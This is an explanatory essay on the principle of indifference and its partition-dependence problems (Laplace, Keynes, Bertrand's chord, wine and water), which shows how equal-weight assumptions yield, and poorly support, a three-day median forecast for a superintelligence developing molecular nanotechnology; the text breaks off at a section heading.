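# The Principle of Indifference as a Basis for Forecasting Unknown Technical Timelines

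## What the principle says and what a forecast of a date requires

The principle of indifference is the rule that alternatives get equal probability when the evidence does not distinguish between them. A person who knows only that a coin lies under one of three cups gives each cup a probability of 1/3. The rule goes back to the early mathematics of games of chance, and statisticians still use it to choose starting probabilities before they see any data.

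Forecasters can also apply the principle to events without precedent. Molecular nanotechnology, for example, would consist of machines, none of which exist yet, that build products to atomic specification, including copies of themselves. Equal weights can yield a median of about three days for a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks) to develop such machines, meaning even odds that the work takes less time than that. How much trust this number deserves depends on the exact content of the principle and on choices a forecaster must make before applying it to a length of time.

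### Laplace's rule and Keynes's name for it

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the rule its classical form in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902), which grew out of a 1795 lecture. In his account, we find an event's probability by first dividing the question into "equally possible" cases, meaning cases whose existence we are equally undecided about. The probability is the number of cases in which the event happens divided by the total number of cases.

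Laplace illustrated this with three urns, A, B and C. One contains only black balls and the other two contain only white balls, and someone is about to draw a ball from C. A person who has no idea which urn contains the black balls gives probability 1/3 to drawing a black ball. If the person learns that A contains only white balls, the probability rises to 1/2, and if they then learn that B does too, it rises to 1. The probability changes with the person's knowledge, although the contents of the urns stay the same. Laplace therefore described probability as relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge.

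An old complaint is that this definition is circular, since it explains probability in terms of cases that are already equally probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* describes one response, from the Soviet mathematician Boris Gnedenko, who treated equal probability as a basic notion that needs no definition. Laplace allowed that cases may be unequal, and called assessing their relative weights one of the most delicate points of the theory.

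The English economist John Maynard Keynes proposed the name "The Principle of Indifference" in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He credited the rule to James (Jakob) Bernoulli and called its customary title, the Principle of Non-Sufficient Reason, "clumsy and unsatisfactory". *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) attributes the older title to Bernoulli as well. That is doubtful, because Keynes credited him only with the rule, and the German physiologist Johannes von Kries introduced the name "Principle of Insufficient Reason" in an 1886 book.

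As Keynes first stated it, the principle covers any set of alternatives among which we have no known reason to prefer one to another; relative to that state of knowledge, all of them are equally probable. In modern notation, let A₁, …, Aₙ be n alternatives of which exactly one is true, and let I be the background information. If I gives no reason to favour any of them, then

P(Aᵢ | I) = 1/n for every i.

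Keynes thought this version too loose because it is hard to give a rule for what counts as a "reason" to prefer one alternative. In his example, an urn holds black and white balls, and we normally take the difference in colour to be no reason for expecting one ball rather than another. But if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin, and someone is pulling them out with a magnet, the difference matters a great deal. Keynes argued that before people can apply the principle, they must already have judged that the known differences between the alternatives are irrelevant, and they cannot get that judgement from a formula. His stricter version requires the relevant evidence to be "symmetrical with regard to the alternatives", meaning that whatever bears on one must have a counterpart that bears on the others in the same way.

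Keynes also had a more basic worry, because he denied that two probabilities can always be compared. If some pairs can't be, then having no reason to rank one probability above the other does not make them equal.

The laws of probability require only that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up correctly, and infinitely many assignments to the faces of a die meet those conditions. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) restates indifference as the condition that swapping the labels of things throughout a problem, in both the evidence and the conclusion, should leave the probability unchanged. The book presents this as a natural consistency condition but not a required part of inductive logic. Equal weights are therefore an additional assumption, which a forecaster can reject without breaking any law of probability.

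### Two people with the same die

People can assign equal probabilities to outcomes for different reasons. Suppose one person has measured a die, found it a regular cube of even density, and watched thousands of throws in which each face came up about equally often. A second person has never seen the die and knows only that its faces are numbered 1 to 6. Both give a probability of 1/6 for a six on the next throw, the first because they know the process is symmetric and the second because they know of no reason to think one face more likely than another.

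The physicist Ariel Caticha illustrates the second situation in *Entropic Inference* (2012) with an imaginary three-sided die. We do not know that the die is fair, but we have no reason to favour any face, so we assign each a probability of 1/3. Saying that the die itself gives each face an equal chance would be a much stronger claim, because a loaded die has unequal chances even if nobody knows which way it is loaded.

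The two grounds give the same probability for a single throw but different probabilities for two throws, as Laplace worked out for a coin. Suppose one side of the coin has a probability of 11/20 and the other 9/20, and we do not know which side has the advantage. The probability of heads on the first throw is the average of 11/20 and 9/20, which is 1/2, as for a fair coin. But the probability of two heads in a row is the average of (11/20)² = 121/400 and (9/20)² = 81/400, which is 101/400, compared with 100/400 for a fair coin. The probability is higher because a first head is some evidence that the coin favours heads, which makes a second head more likely.

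The gap hardly matters with a bias this small. The extreme case is a coin that has either two heads or two tails. The probability of heads on the first throw is still 1/2, and so is the probability of two heads in a row, or two hundred. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example, from the philosopher Patrick Maher, to separate two senses of the word "probability". The probability of heads is 1/2 in the sense that depends on available evidence, but in the physical sense it is either 0 or 1, and we do not know which. Someone who said 1/2 out of ignorance may have to abandon that figure after one head, whereas someone who has established that a coin is fair has no reason to change it.

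Ignorance is also easy to misdescribe. Caticha gives the example of a person who reasons that the three-sided die, whatever its shape, must have some average number of spots per throw, r, between 1 and 3. She spreads her probability over the possible values of the unknown r, and for each value she chooses the most even distribution over the faces that has that average. The face with two spots gets 1/3 if r is exactly 2 and less than 1/3 otherwise, so its probability averaged over r is below 1/3. She has concluded that the die is biased against two, although she knew nothing about it. If she had numbered the faces differently, the bias would have fallen on another face. Caticha traces the mistake to her treating the average as the relevant unknown, because she can't single out a relevant quantity without claiming some knowledge of the die.

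### Credence, partition, prior and median

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, as opposed to a measured frequency. The answers in the urn example are credences. So is any probability a forecaster gives to an invention nobody has made yet, because there are no past trials to count.

A partition divides the possibilities into alternatives of which exactly one is true. The six faces of a die form a partition of the results of a throw, and so do "six" and "not six". Someone has to choose a partition before the principle can distribute probability over it, so different partitions of the same question can lead to different answers.

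A prior is the probability distribution held before a piece of evidence is taken into account. To update it with Bayes's theorem, one multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The encyclopedia's example is a factory with three machines that make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4%, 2% and 4% are faulty. An inspector picks an item at random, finds it faulty, and wants to know which machine made it. If the inspector knows the production figures, the priors are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the updated probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. An inspector who did not know those figures might start from 1/3 for each machine and would arrive at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Both inspectors reason correctly from the same evidence, but their probabilities for the third machine differ by 20 percentage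 points.

The median of a forecast is the time by which the event has a 50% probability of having happened. Laplace calculated medians of this kind for lotteries. For a lottery in which each draw produces one of 10,000 numbers, he found that the probability that every number has appeared is slightly below 50% after 95,767 draws and slightly above 50% after 95,768. He could be this precise because he knew how the lottery worked. A forecaster who gives equal weight to the possible values of an unknown duration can also calculate a median, but has no such knowledge to base it on.

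### When the unknown is a length of time

A die comes with its list of alternatives. A duration does not, and this leaves the forecaster with decisions that the principle cannot make.

Any stretch of time contains infinitely many moments, so a forecaster cannot give each one the same positive probability. The forecaster has to give equal probability to equal intervals instead, and must therefore decide which intervals count as equal. One obvious choice is to measure them in hours. Another is to compare ratios, so that the interval from 1 hour to 10 counts as equal to the interval from 10 to 100, and every order of magnitude (a factor of ten) gets the same probability.

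Keynes wrote down the general form. Suppose a quantity x must lie between a and b. Equal weight for equal intervals of x gives the probability that x lies between c and d as

(d − c) / (b − a).

If we measure the same quantity by some other function f(x) that rises steadily with x, and treat equal intervals of f(x) as equally probable, we get

(f(d) − f(c)) / (f(b) − f(a)).

The two expressions refer to the same event but generally differ, and Keynes counted this against the principle. For durations, the two usual choices are time and its logarithm.

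The uniform distribution on the range from a to b gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. The probability that the event has happened by time t is (t − a)/(b − a). Setting this equal to 1/2 gives the median:

median = (a + b)/2.

The log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals of equal ratio. Here f is the logarithm, and the probability that the event has happened by time t is log(t/a)/log(b/a). The median is the time at which log(t/a) reaches half of log(b/a), so that t/a is the square root of b/a, and

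median = √(ab).

If a repair will take between 1 and 100 hours and nothing else is known about its duration, a uniform distribution gives a median of 50.5 hours. A log-uniform distribution gives a median of 10 hours, because 10 is the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. The two distributions also differ substantially at other percentiles.

| Repair finished within | Uniform | Log-uniform |
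|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1% | 15% |
| 10 hours | 9% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 23% | 69% |
| 50.5 hours | 50% | 85% |
| 100 hours | 100% | 100% |

The principle of indifference gives equal weight to each possibility. Before using it to forecast a date, one must choose the quantity over which to spread credence evenly.

The forecaster also has to choose the ends of the range, because a duration may have no upper limit. If every week of an endless future had the same probability, the total would exceed 1 after finitely many weeks if that probability were above zero, however small, and would be zero otherwise. Equal weights therefore require an upper limit. The logarithmic scale also needs a lower limit above zero, since infinitely many factors of ten separate one hour from no time at all.

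The forecast depends on these limits. If the repair might take up to 1,000 hours, the uniform median rises from 50.5 to 500.5 hours and the log-uniform median from 10 to about 32. If the upper limit stays at 100 hours but the repair might take as little as six minutes, the uniform median barely changes, while the log-uniform median drops to about 3 hours. The uniform median therefore depends almost entirely on the upper limit, whereas a tenfold change in either limit multiplies or divides the log-uniform median by √10.

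Finally, the repair may be impossible. If "never" is a possible outcome, the forecaster must give it some probability and spread the rest over the possible times. If "never" has a probability of 20%, the median is the time by which 62.5% of the remaining 80% has accumulated, since that makes 50% of the total. For the range from 1 to 100 hours, the median is about 63 hours on the uniform scale and 18 hours on the logarithmic one. If "never" has a probability above 50%, the forecast has no median. Equal weights don't settle the probability of "never", because it depends on how the alternatives are divided. It is 1/2 if the only other alternative is "at some time", and 1/3 if the others are "1 to 10 hours" and "10 to 100 hours". A forecaster who leaves out "never" is forecasting only how long the repair takes if it succeeds.

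## How equal weights produce a median of three days for nanotechnology

Nobody appears to have published a derivation of the three-day estimate, so these two calculations are reconstructions. One lists the everyday units of time from seconds to years and takes the middle one. The other spreads credence evenly over the orders of magnitude between one minute and 30 years. Both give a median of just under three days. The idea that a superintelligence might need only days is older and did not originally rely on equal weights.

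### The "few days" scenario

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a scenario in which an AI that thinks enormously faster than people solves a hard scientific problem, gets outside companies to make its first designs, and uses each machine to build a better one. A few days later it has full molecular nanotechnology. The story illustrates how fast events could move if every step went well, and Yudkowsky assigned no probability to the timeline of a few days. *Contra EY*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that he told a similar story in 2022 without an explicit timeline.

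The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has explained where the few days might come from. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, seems to have thought that human scientists could achieve it within his lifetime if they made a great effort. As Kokotajlo reads him, Yudkowsky accepts this and adds the hypothesis that superintelligences can do research several orders of magnitude faster than human scientists. Thirty years of work would then take a few days. Someone who agrees with Drexler but rejects the few days therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky about superintelligence, not about nanotechnology.

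This reasoning depends on the size of the speed-up. Thirty years is about 10,957 days, so finishing in three days means working roughly 3,650 times as fast. The work would take 11 days at 1,000 times the speed and 26 hours at 10,000 times. One sceptic in the same discussion doubted that AI would speed up the work more than tenfold, because many engineering steps do not go faster with more intelligence. With a tenfold speed-up, the work would take three years.

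A single speed-up may not exist. In a 2011 debate reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky thought the first computer emulation of a human brain might run at a thousandth of human speed or at a thousand times human speed, depending on the cost of computing power at the time. He hoped to build an AI so unlike a human that nobody could directly compare its speed with a person's. It would be very fast at some problems, and if it were much faster than people at every problem, it would already be approaching superintelligence.

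The three-day estimate covers the time from the arrival of superintelligence to the first working nanotechnology. Two other sources give estimates in days for earlier and later stages. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work, describes a "fast takeoff" as one in which an AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes to days. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that tiny robots, once developed, could eventually copy themselves in a few days or weeks.

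### An earlier argument from indifference

Yudkowsky has also applied the principle of indifference to an AI timescale, although for a different event. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (Yudkowsky, 2008) introduced the term "antiprediction" for a claim that sounds startling but stays close to an even spread of credence. Its first example was a man who told a reporter that his odds of winning a lottery were fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. The man gave equal weight to "win" and "not win", when he should have given it to every combination of balls. "You won't win" is an antiprediction, which sounds like a confident claim only to someone who has paid too much attention to one small part of the possibilities.

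Yudkowsky then considered the claim that an AI might go from below human ability to above it in less than a week. He argued that nothing makes human timescales special on an exponential scale running from the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, to the age of the universe. A week seems a natural unit to people because of the speed at which they live. For an AI on 2-gigahertz processors, he expected the change to take either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations or more than 10¹⁹, because the region between them "isn't all that wide a target". At two billion operations a second, those limits are about six days and 158 years, so he concluded that the change would take "less than a week or more than a century".

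Yudkowsky then set aside the second possibility, reasoning that a faster AI would overtake any AI that needed a century. This step requires a premise about competition between AIs, which does not follow from the principle of indifference. He called the argument "a pretty naive version of the timescale story".

The argument also works only on a very wide scale. About 61 orders of magnitude separate the Planck time from the age of the universe, and the four he skipped make up roughly 7% of them. On a scale of six orders of magnitude, the same four would make up two-thirds. But the full scale is unsuitable for forecasting, because a log-uniform distribution over it has a median of less than a trillionth of a second.

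### Seven units of time

The simpler route to three days starts from seven units of time: seconds, minutes, hours, days, weeks, months and years. A forecaster who has no idea which unit will best describe the time a superintelligence needs might give each a probability of 1/7. Seconds, minutes and hours then total 3/7, or 43%, and adding days brings the total to 4/7, or 57%, so the median falls within "days".

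To turn that into a number, the forecaster has to decide how to spread the 1/7 within the unit. The total reaches 50% when half of the probability for "days" has accumulated. If "days" means anything from one day to seven, and credence within it is even on a logarithmic scale, the median is

√(1 × 7) ≈ 2.6 days.

If credence is even across the days themselves, the median is 4 days.

This forecast only resembles a logarithmic one. Each unit is longer than the one before, but the ratios differ a good deal. A minute is 60 seconds and a day is 24 hours, while a week is only seven days and a month is a little over four weeks. "Days", "weeks" and "months" together cover a factor of about 365 and get 3/7 of the probability, while "seconds" and "minutes" cover a factor of 3,600 and get only 2/7. If "years" means one to ten years, the full range runs from one second to ten years, and a log-uniform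 distribution over it has a median of about 5 hours.

The list could easily have been different, and the median would have changed with it. Adding "decades" and "centuries" to the original seven units makes "weeks" the middle unit and moves the median to about 15 days. Removing "weeks" from the original seven moves it to one day, and adding "never" as an eighth alternative moves it to seven days. Bostrom's takeoff categories are minutes to days, months or years, and decades or centuries. He used them for a different question and without equal weights, but a forecaster who borrowed them and gave each a probability of 1/3 would get a median of about 11 months.

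### From one minute to thirty years

The other route does without named units and uses a log-uniform distribution with explicit limits. Suppose the work will take at least one minute and at most 30 years. Thirty years is about 15.8 million minutes, and the median of a log-uniform distribution is the square root of the product of its limits, so

median = √(1 × 15,778,800) ≈ 3,972 minutes ≈ 2.8 days.

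Kokotajlo's reading allows the same calculation to be done in terms of speed-up. Suppose human scientists would need 30 years, and a superintelligence would be faster by an unknown factor between 1 and 15.8 million. Giving each factor of ten in the speed-up equal probability produces the same distribution of finishing times, with a median speed-up of about 4,000. Setting the lower limit at one minute therefore amounts to assuming that a speed-up between 1 million and 10 million is as likely as one between 1 and 10.

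Although the median is three days, the distribution is spread evenly over 7.2 orders of magnitude, so each factor of ten has a probability of about 14%.

| Nanotechnology developed within | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% |
| 1 day | 44% |
| 1 week | 56% |
| 30 days | 64% |
| 1 year | 79% |
| 10 years | 93% |
| 30 years | 100% |

The probability that the work takes more than a year is about 21%. The probability that it takes between one and seven days is only 12%, although that range contains the median. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 5 minutes to 5.7 years. The mean is 1.8 years, roughly 240 times the median, because a small probability of a very long duration raises the average a lot.

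"Three days" is therefore a poor description of what someone with these credences expects. They think the work is slightly more likely than not to take less than a week, but they also see a one in five chance that it takes more than a year. The median would be of little use to them in planning for the slow outcomes.

The result also depends on the logarithmic scale. With the same two limits, a uniform distribution over time has a median of 15 years, and a uniform distribution over speed has a median of about two minutes.

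### How the limits determine the median

Suppose the forecaster keeps the logarithmic scale and changes only the limits or the probability of "never". The last column of the table counts "never" as taking more than a year.

| Lower limit | Upper limit | Probability of "never" | Median | More than a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 years | 0% | 2.8 days | 21% |
| 1 minute | 300 years | 0% | 8.7 days | 30% |
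| 1 second | 30 years | 0% | 8.5 hours | 16% |
| 1 hour | 30 years | 0% | 21 days | 27% |
| 1 day | 30 years | 0% | 105 days | 37% |
| 30 days | 30 years | 0% | 1.6 years | 58% |
| 1 minute | 30 years | 20% | 22 days | 36% |

The medians range from 8.5 hours to 1.6 years, although every row uses equal weights. The formula √(ab) depends only on the lower limit a and the upper limit b. Relevant facts about chemistry, laboratories or AI can therefore affect the median only if they lead the forecaster to change the limits or the probability of "never", or to abandon equal weights.

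Very different beliefs can also lead to the same median. If the two limits, in days, multiply to 9, the median is three days. This is true of one hour and 216 days, and of one minute and about 35 years. A forecaster with the first pair is certain that the work will take less than a year, while one with the second sees a 21% chance that it will take longer. If they reported only their medians, they would seem to agree.

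The median is low mainly because of the lower limit. Raising the upper limit from 30 to 300 years multiplies the median by about 3, while raising the lower limit from one minute to 30 days, which is 43,200 times as long, multiplies it by about 208. A lower limit far below any plausible duration shifts the forecast toward short durations, because on a logarithmic scale every extra factor of ten at the bottom takes probability away from the longer ones. It is easy to choose such a limit carelessly, since one minute can seem cautious when hardly anyone would claim that the work could take less. Extending the range down to one second cuts the median from 2.8 days to 8.5 hours, even though the forecaster has no new evidence.

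A forecaster can test the lower limit by checking whether its consequences are believable. The original limits imply a 25% chance that a superintelligence goes from having no nanotechnology to having it in under an hour, including any physical work. A forecaster who finds that far too high implicitly rejects either the one-minute limit or equal weights near it. If they think ordering, making and checking anything physical must take at least a day, their median is 105 days. If they think it must take at least a month, their median is more than a year and a half.

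The 30-year figure used as the upper limit has a little more support. *Contra EY* estimates "30+ years" for a technology with little earlier research to build on, based on cases that took 27 to 63 years. The essay applies this estimate to AI as well, arguing that however intelligent an AI was, it would still need humans to carry out its experiments. But the three-day calculation uses the essay's minimum as its maximum. If the limits were 30 and 300 years instead, equal weights would give a median of about 95 years.

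Kokotajlo's reading uses 30 years as a starting point for AI to improve on. That makes 30 years a natural maximum if AI can only speed the work up and human scientists could finish in that time. If they would need 300 years, the second row of the table applies.

A 20% probability of "never" raises the median from 2.8 days to about 22, because it leaves less probability for the possible durations. The forecaster also has to decide whether "never" means that physics rules out such machines or only that no superintelligence ever builds them.

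Setting better limits would require a more precise question. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes choosing a specific technology, defining it concretely and stating assumptions about the AI before estimating how long the AI would take or what resources it would need. The assumptions could cover the number of AI workers, their speed and the physical equipment they can control. The three-day calculation specifies none of them. A single system with no laboratory and a million fast copies with their own factories would both count as a superintelligence, but it is hard to see why the same lower limit should apply to both.

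Traders in a prediction market on nearly the same question expected a much longer wait than the equal-weights forecast gives. Manifold Markets' *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take* is a play-money market on the time until the first general-purpose molecular assembler, a machine that can build any physically permitted structure to atomic specification. Traders put only about 4% on the first week, compared with 56% in the log-uniform forecast. They put 51% on 181 to 365 days, which contains their median, and 39% on more than a year. The market had little trading, so the prices are weak evidence about nanotechnology. They are also not directly comparable with the three-day estimate, because the market's definition of superintelligence requires only that an AI match the best humans at every cognitive task, and the assembler needs independent validation by at least two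 expert groups. Equal weights over the market's nine possible answers, one of which covers cases such as physical impossibility, would give a median of about four months.

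## The theoretical objection that the answer depends on how the alternatives are divided

A forecaster who adds "decades" and "centuries" to a list of seven time units moves the median for nanotechnology from a few days to about two weeks without learning anything. This is an example of partition dependence, in which the probability of an event changes when someone divides the same possibilities differently. Critics have raised this objection to the principle of indifference since the nineteenth century, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen regards it as settled that the principle does not assign probabilities uniquely. The problem arises even with two or three alternatives and gets worse when the unknown is a continuous quantity such as a duration.

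### Splitting one alternative

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes considered a book whose colour is unknown. If we have no reason to prefer "this book is red" to "this book is not red", each gets a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and to blue, but three mutually exclusive colours cannot each have a probability of 1/2. Keynes argued that counting the possible colours first does not help, because any proposition has infinitely many others that exclude it. The reasoning can also lead to the absurd conclusion that anything red must be a book, if "it is a red book" and "it is red" are both given a probability of 1/2.

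In another example, we know that a man lives in France, Great Britain or Ireland, but nothing about the size or population of any of them. We have no reason to think one more likely than another, so each gets a probability of 1/3, which makes him twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But we also have no reason to think the British Isles more likely than France, or less, so France gets 1/2. Keynes found it implausible that the number of names we happen to know for parts of a territory could be evidence about where a man lives.

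Such a change in probability can reverse a decision. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) considers a choice between two options with two possible states of the world. The first option is worth 8 in state one and 2 in state two, and the second is worth 1 and 7. With equal weights, the first option has the higher average, 5 against 4. If someone splits state two into two duplicates, each of the three states gets a weight of 1/3, and the second option has the higher average, 5 against 4, although nothing about the options or the world has changed.

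People can also disagree about which alternatives to count. In a card problem that Keynes borrowed from von Kries, two cards from different packs lie face down, and someone turns over a black one. If the four combinations of colours were equally likely at the start, counting black-red and red-black separately, the probability that the other card is black is 1/2. But if "both black", "both red" and "one of each" were equally likely, it is 2/3. Keynes preferred the first answer because "one of each" can happen in two ways. But on that view we learn nothing about one card from the colour of the other, and if we treated an urn with an unknown mixture of balls the same way, no one could learn about the mixture by drawing from it.

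### Keynes's restriction

Keynes thought these contradictions had a common source. The principle treated alternatives as equals although one of them contained, or might contain, more alternatives of the same kind than another did. He therefore ruled that it does not apply to a pair of alternatives if we know that either can be split into two smaller ones that

- have the same form as the original pair,
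- exclude each other, and
- are both possible on the evidence.

The faces of a die meet the condition because "the die shows a four" does not divide into two statements about faces. Countries meet it if we define "country" so that no country contains two others. The condition about form is needed because we can split any claim by adding something irrelevant, such as whether it is raining.

Suppose a forecaster gives "within a week" and "later" a probability of 1/2 each, so that the median is exactly one week. "Later" splits into "in the second week" and "after the second week", which are both possible, exclude each other, and, like the original pair, place the arrival of nanotechnology in an interval. "Within a week" also splits, into "on the first day" and "on days two to seven", so both alternatives fail Keynes's test. He excluded every pair of a proposition and its denial, as well as ranges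 of a continuous quantity, since every range contains two smaller ones. The seven units from seconds to years fail too, because "days" divides into "one to three days" and "four to seven days".

Keynes allowed a continuous line to be divided into equal segments of a fixed length, because the statement that a point lies in one segment cannot be split into two statements about segments of that length. Thirty years contain about 1,565 weeks, so this method gives the first week a probability of only 0.06%. But a forecaster could also divide the range into segments that each span a factor of ten, and none of these contains two others. The log-uniform forecast, which gives the first week 56%, therefore seems to meet Keynes's condition too.

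Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, found that this method reintroduced a contradiction that Keynes himself had described. Suppose the specific volume of a substance, its volume per unit of mass, lies between 1 and 3. Equal weights make it as likely to lie below 2 as above. Density is the reciprocal of specific volume, so it must lie between 1/3 and 1, and equal weights make it as likely to lie below 2/3 as above. But a density of 2/3 corresponds to a specific volume of 1.5, so the two calculations give different midpoints for the same unknown. Ramsey pointed out that equal segments of density and equal segments of specific volume both meet Keynes's conditions.

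Keynes's partial answer was that these quantities have no definite units for deciding which ranges are equal. Time does have such units, but that alone does not justify a uniform distribution over it. Two hours can be equally long without being equally likely to contain a discovery, and Keynes's own version of the principle requires a separate judgement that the differences between them are irrelevant. He was also sceptical of an earlier proposal to count the smallest intervals that physics can distinguish. We may not know how many there are, and even if we do, counting them may only give us another conventional scale.

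Ramsey would have limited the principle to a finite number of fully specific alternatives, such as the results of throwing dice or drawing cards. He concluded that there is no probability to find for a point on a line. If he was right, indifference alone gives no median for a development time.

### Wine and water

A glass contains wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of wine to water, x, lies between 1/3 and 3. What is the probability that x is at most 2? Equal weight for equal intervals of x gives

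P(x ≤ 2) = (2 − 1/3) / (3 − 1/3) = 5/8.

We could equally have described the mixture by the ratio of water to wine, y = 1/x, which also lies between 1/3 and 3. The ratio x is at most 2 exactly when y is at least 1/2, and equal weight for equal intervals of y gives

P(y ≥ 1/2) = (3 − 1/2) / (3 − 1/3) = 15/16.

The same set of mixtures has a probability of 62.5% in one calculation and 93.75% in the other. If we use the share of wine in the glass instead, which lies between 1/4 and 3/4, the probability is 5/6, or about 83.3%.

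*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) argues that there is no reason to prefer one of the two ratios over the other, using a version of the problem in which the ratio lies between 1/2 and 2. If we exchange the words "wine" and "water", each description turns into the other, so any reason for preferring x would be an equally good reason for preferring y. The range from 1/3 to 3 has the same symmetry. A distribution that respects the symmetry must have the same form for both ratios. This rules out the uniform distribution but allows the log-uniform distribution and infinitely many others, and the symmetry gives no reason to choose among them.

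### A random chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous example in 1889. Someone draws a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, at random. What is the probability that it is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits exactly inside the circle? Each side of that triangle lies half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. There are three natural ways to apply equal weights:

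- Fix one end of the chord and give every direction equal weight. The long chords fall within the triangle's 60-degree angle, out of 180 degrees, and the answer is 1/3.
- Fix the direction and give equal weight to every distance from the centre. Half of the distances produce long chords, and the answer is 1/2.
- Give equal weight to every position of the midpoint inside the circle. The midpoints of long chords fill a smaller circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

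The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argued that only 1/2 is correct. Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's size, its position or the direction from which anyone looks at it. Jaynes reasoned that if the question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on any of these. He imagined the chords as long straws thrown onto a circle on the floor and worked out what this independence requires.

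Because the viewing direction does not matter, the probability density of the midpoint can depend only on its distance r from the centre. Because the size of the circle does not matter either, the density must have the form

f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q),

where R is the radius of the circle and q is an unknown positive constant. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. The method of random directions, which gave 1/3, does not produce a density of this form and drops out. The other two methods survive, with q = 1 and q = 2. Finally, the same straw can cross two circles that lie slightly apart, and the probabilities for both circles can agree only if q = 1. That leaves 1/2.

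Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then threw broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful throws agreed closely with the prediction. The prediction was for throwers whose aim is poor compared with the size of the circle. Jaynes noted that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution of chords, and he did not claim that indifference makes things happen equally often.

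In *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Nicholas Shackel sorts the possible solutions into two strategies. One is to say that Bertrand's wording covers several questions, each with its own answer. The other, which Jaynes followed, is to try to show that the question is well posed. Shackel argues that neither has resolved the paradox. Separating the questions does not help someone who has only the original question and must still choose among three answers. Shackel also rejects the method that gives 1/4, because the centre of the circle is the midpoint of every diameter and so does not pick out a single chord.

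Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, repairs that last defect by leaving out diameters, which changes none of the three answers. His more damaging objection to Jaynes is that the effect of moving the circle depends on how someone produces the chords. Where a straw lands doesn't depend on the circle, so moving the circle changes the midpoint of the chord. But if someone throws darts and draws the chord that has the dart's position as its midpoint, the same three symmetries lead to 1/4. With a spinner that selects one end of the chord and then its direction, they lead to 1/3. Drory concludes that Jaynes had analysed straw-throwing, which is why straw-throwing confirmed his answer. Drory's own experiment also supported a result from symmetry, but a different one from Jaynes's.

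A forecaster of nanotechnology is in a worse position than Jaynes, who had a process he could analyse and repeat 128 times. Nobody can repeatedly sample development times for superintelligences. A forecaster could sensibly model how such work proceeds, but the model would rely on beliefs about research and engineering rather than on indifference.

### Two minutes or fifteen years

Time and speed are reciprocals, like the two wine ratios. Let T be the time a superintelligence needs, in minutes, between a = 1 and b = 15,778,800 (30 years). A uniform distribution over T has its median at the midpoint, (a + b)/2, which is about 7.9 million minutes, or 15 years.

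Now let the unknown be the speed of the work, S = 1/T, measured in completed projects per minute. It lies between 1/b and 1/a. The work is finished by time t exactly when the speed is at least 1/t, so giving equal weight to equal intervals of speed means that

P(T ≤ t) = (1/a − 1/t) / (1/a − 1/b).

Setting this equal to 1/2 gives 1/t = (1/a + 1/b)/2, and therefore

t = 2ab / (a + b) ≈ 2 minutes.

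The lower limit almost entirely determines this result, because very short times take up most of the range of speeds. Projects that take between one and two minutes occupy half of the range, while those that take between one and 30 years occupy about two millionths of it.

| Equal weight for equal | Median | Within an hour | Within a week | More than a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intervals of time | 15 years | less than 0.001% | 0.06% | 97% |
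| ratios of time | 2.8 days | 25% | 56% | 21% |
| intervals of speed | 2 minutes | 98% | 99.99% | less than 0.001% |

The medians for time and speed differ by a factor of almost four million, although both forecasters have the same limits and evidence. Speed is a natural choice of unknown because, on Kokotajlo's reading, the open question is how much faster a superintelligence would be than human scientists. Giving equal weight to equal intervals of that speed-up also gives the two-minute median.

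The median of 2.8 days lies exactly halfway between the other two on a logarithmic scale. This would be true for any pair of limits a and b, since the product of (a + b)/2 and 2ab/(a + b) is always ab, so the median's position adds no evidence for three days, even if it may look like a reasonable compromise.

Other scales give other medians. If the number of workers on a project grows steadily from zero, their total labour grows with the square of time. A forecaster who gives equal weight to equal amounts of labour, again between one minute and 30 years, gets a median of about 21 years. Keynes observed that a suitable choice of scale can make the two parts of any division of a range equally probable. A forecaster can therefore obtain any median between the two limits.

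Most people would reject both the two-minute median and a 97% chance that a superintelligence takes more than a year, or at least want a good argument for them. But their reasons would come from their beliefs about chemistry, laboratories and intelligence, and someone without those beliefs would have no grounds for finding either figure strange.

Some probabilities barely depend on how the alternatives are divided. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré considered a roulette-like wheel with many narrow compartments, alternately black and white. If the probability varies smoothly around the wheel, black and white are about equally likely, whatever the exact distribution. Similarly, all three distributions in the table would give a probability close to 50% that nanotechnology takes an odd number of seconds. But "within a week" covers one continuous part of the range, so its probability depends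 on the overall shape of the distribution.

### Norton's case against a single distribution

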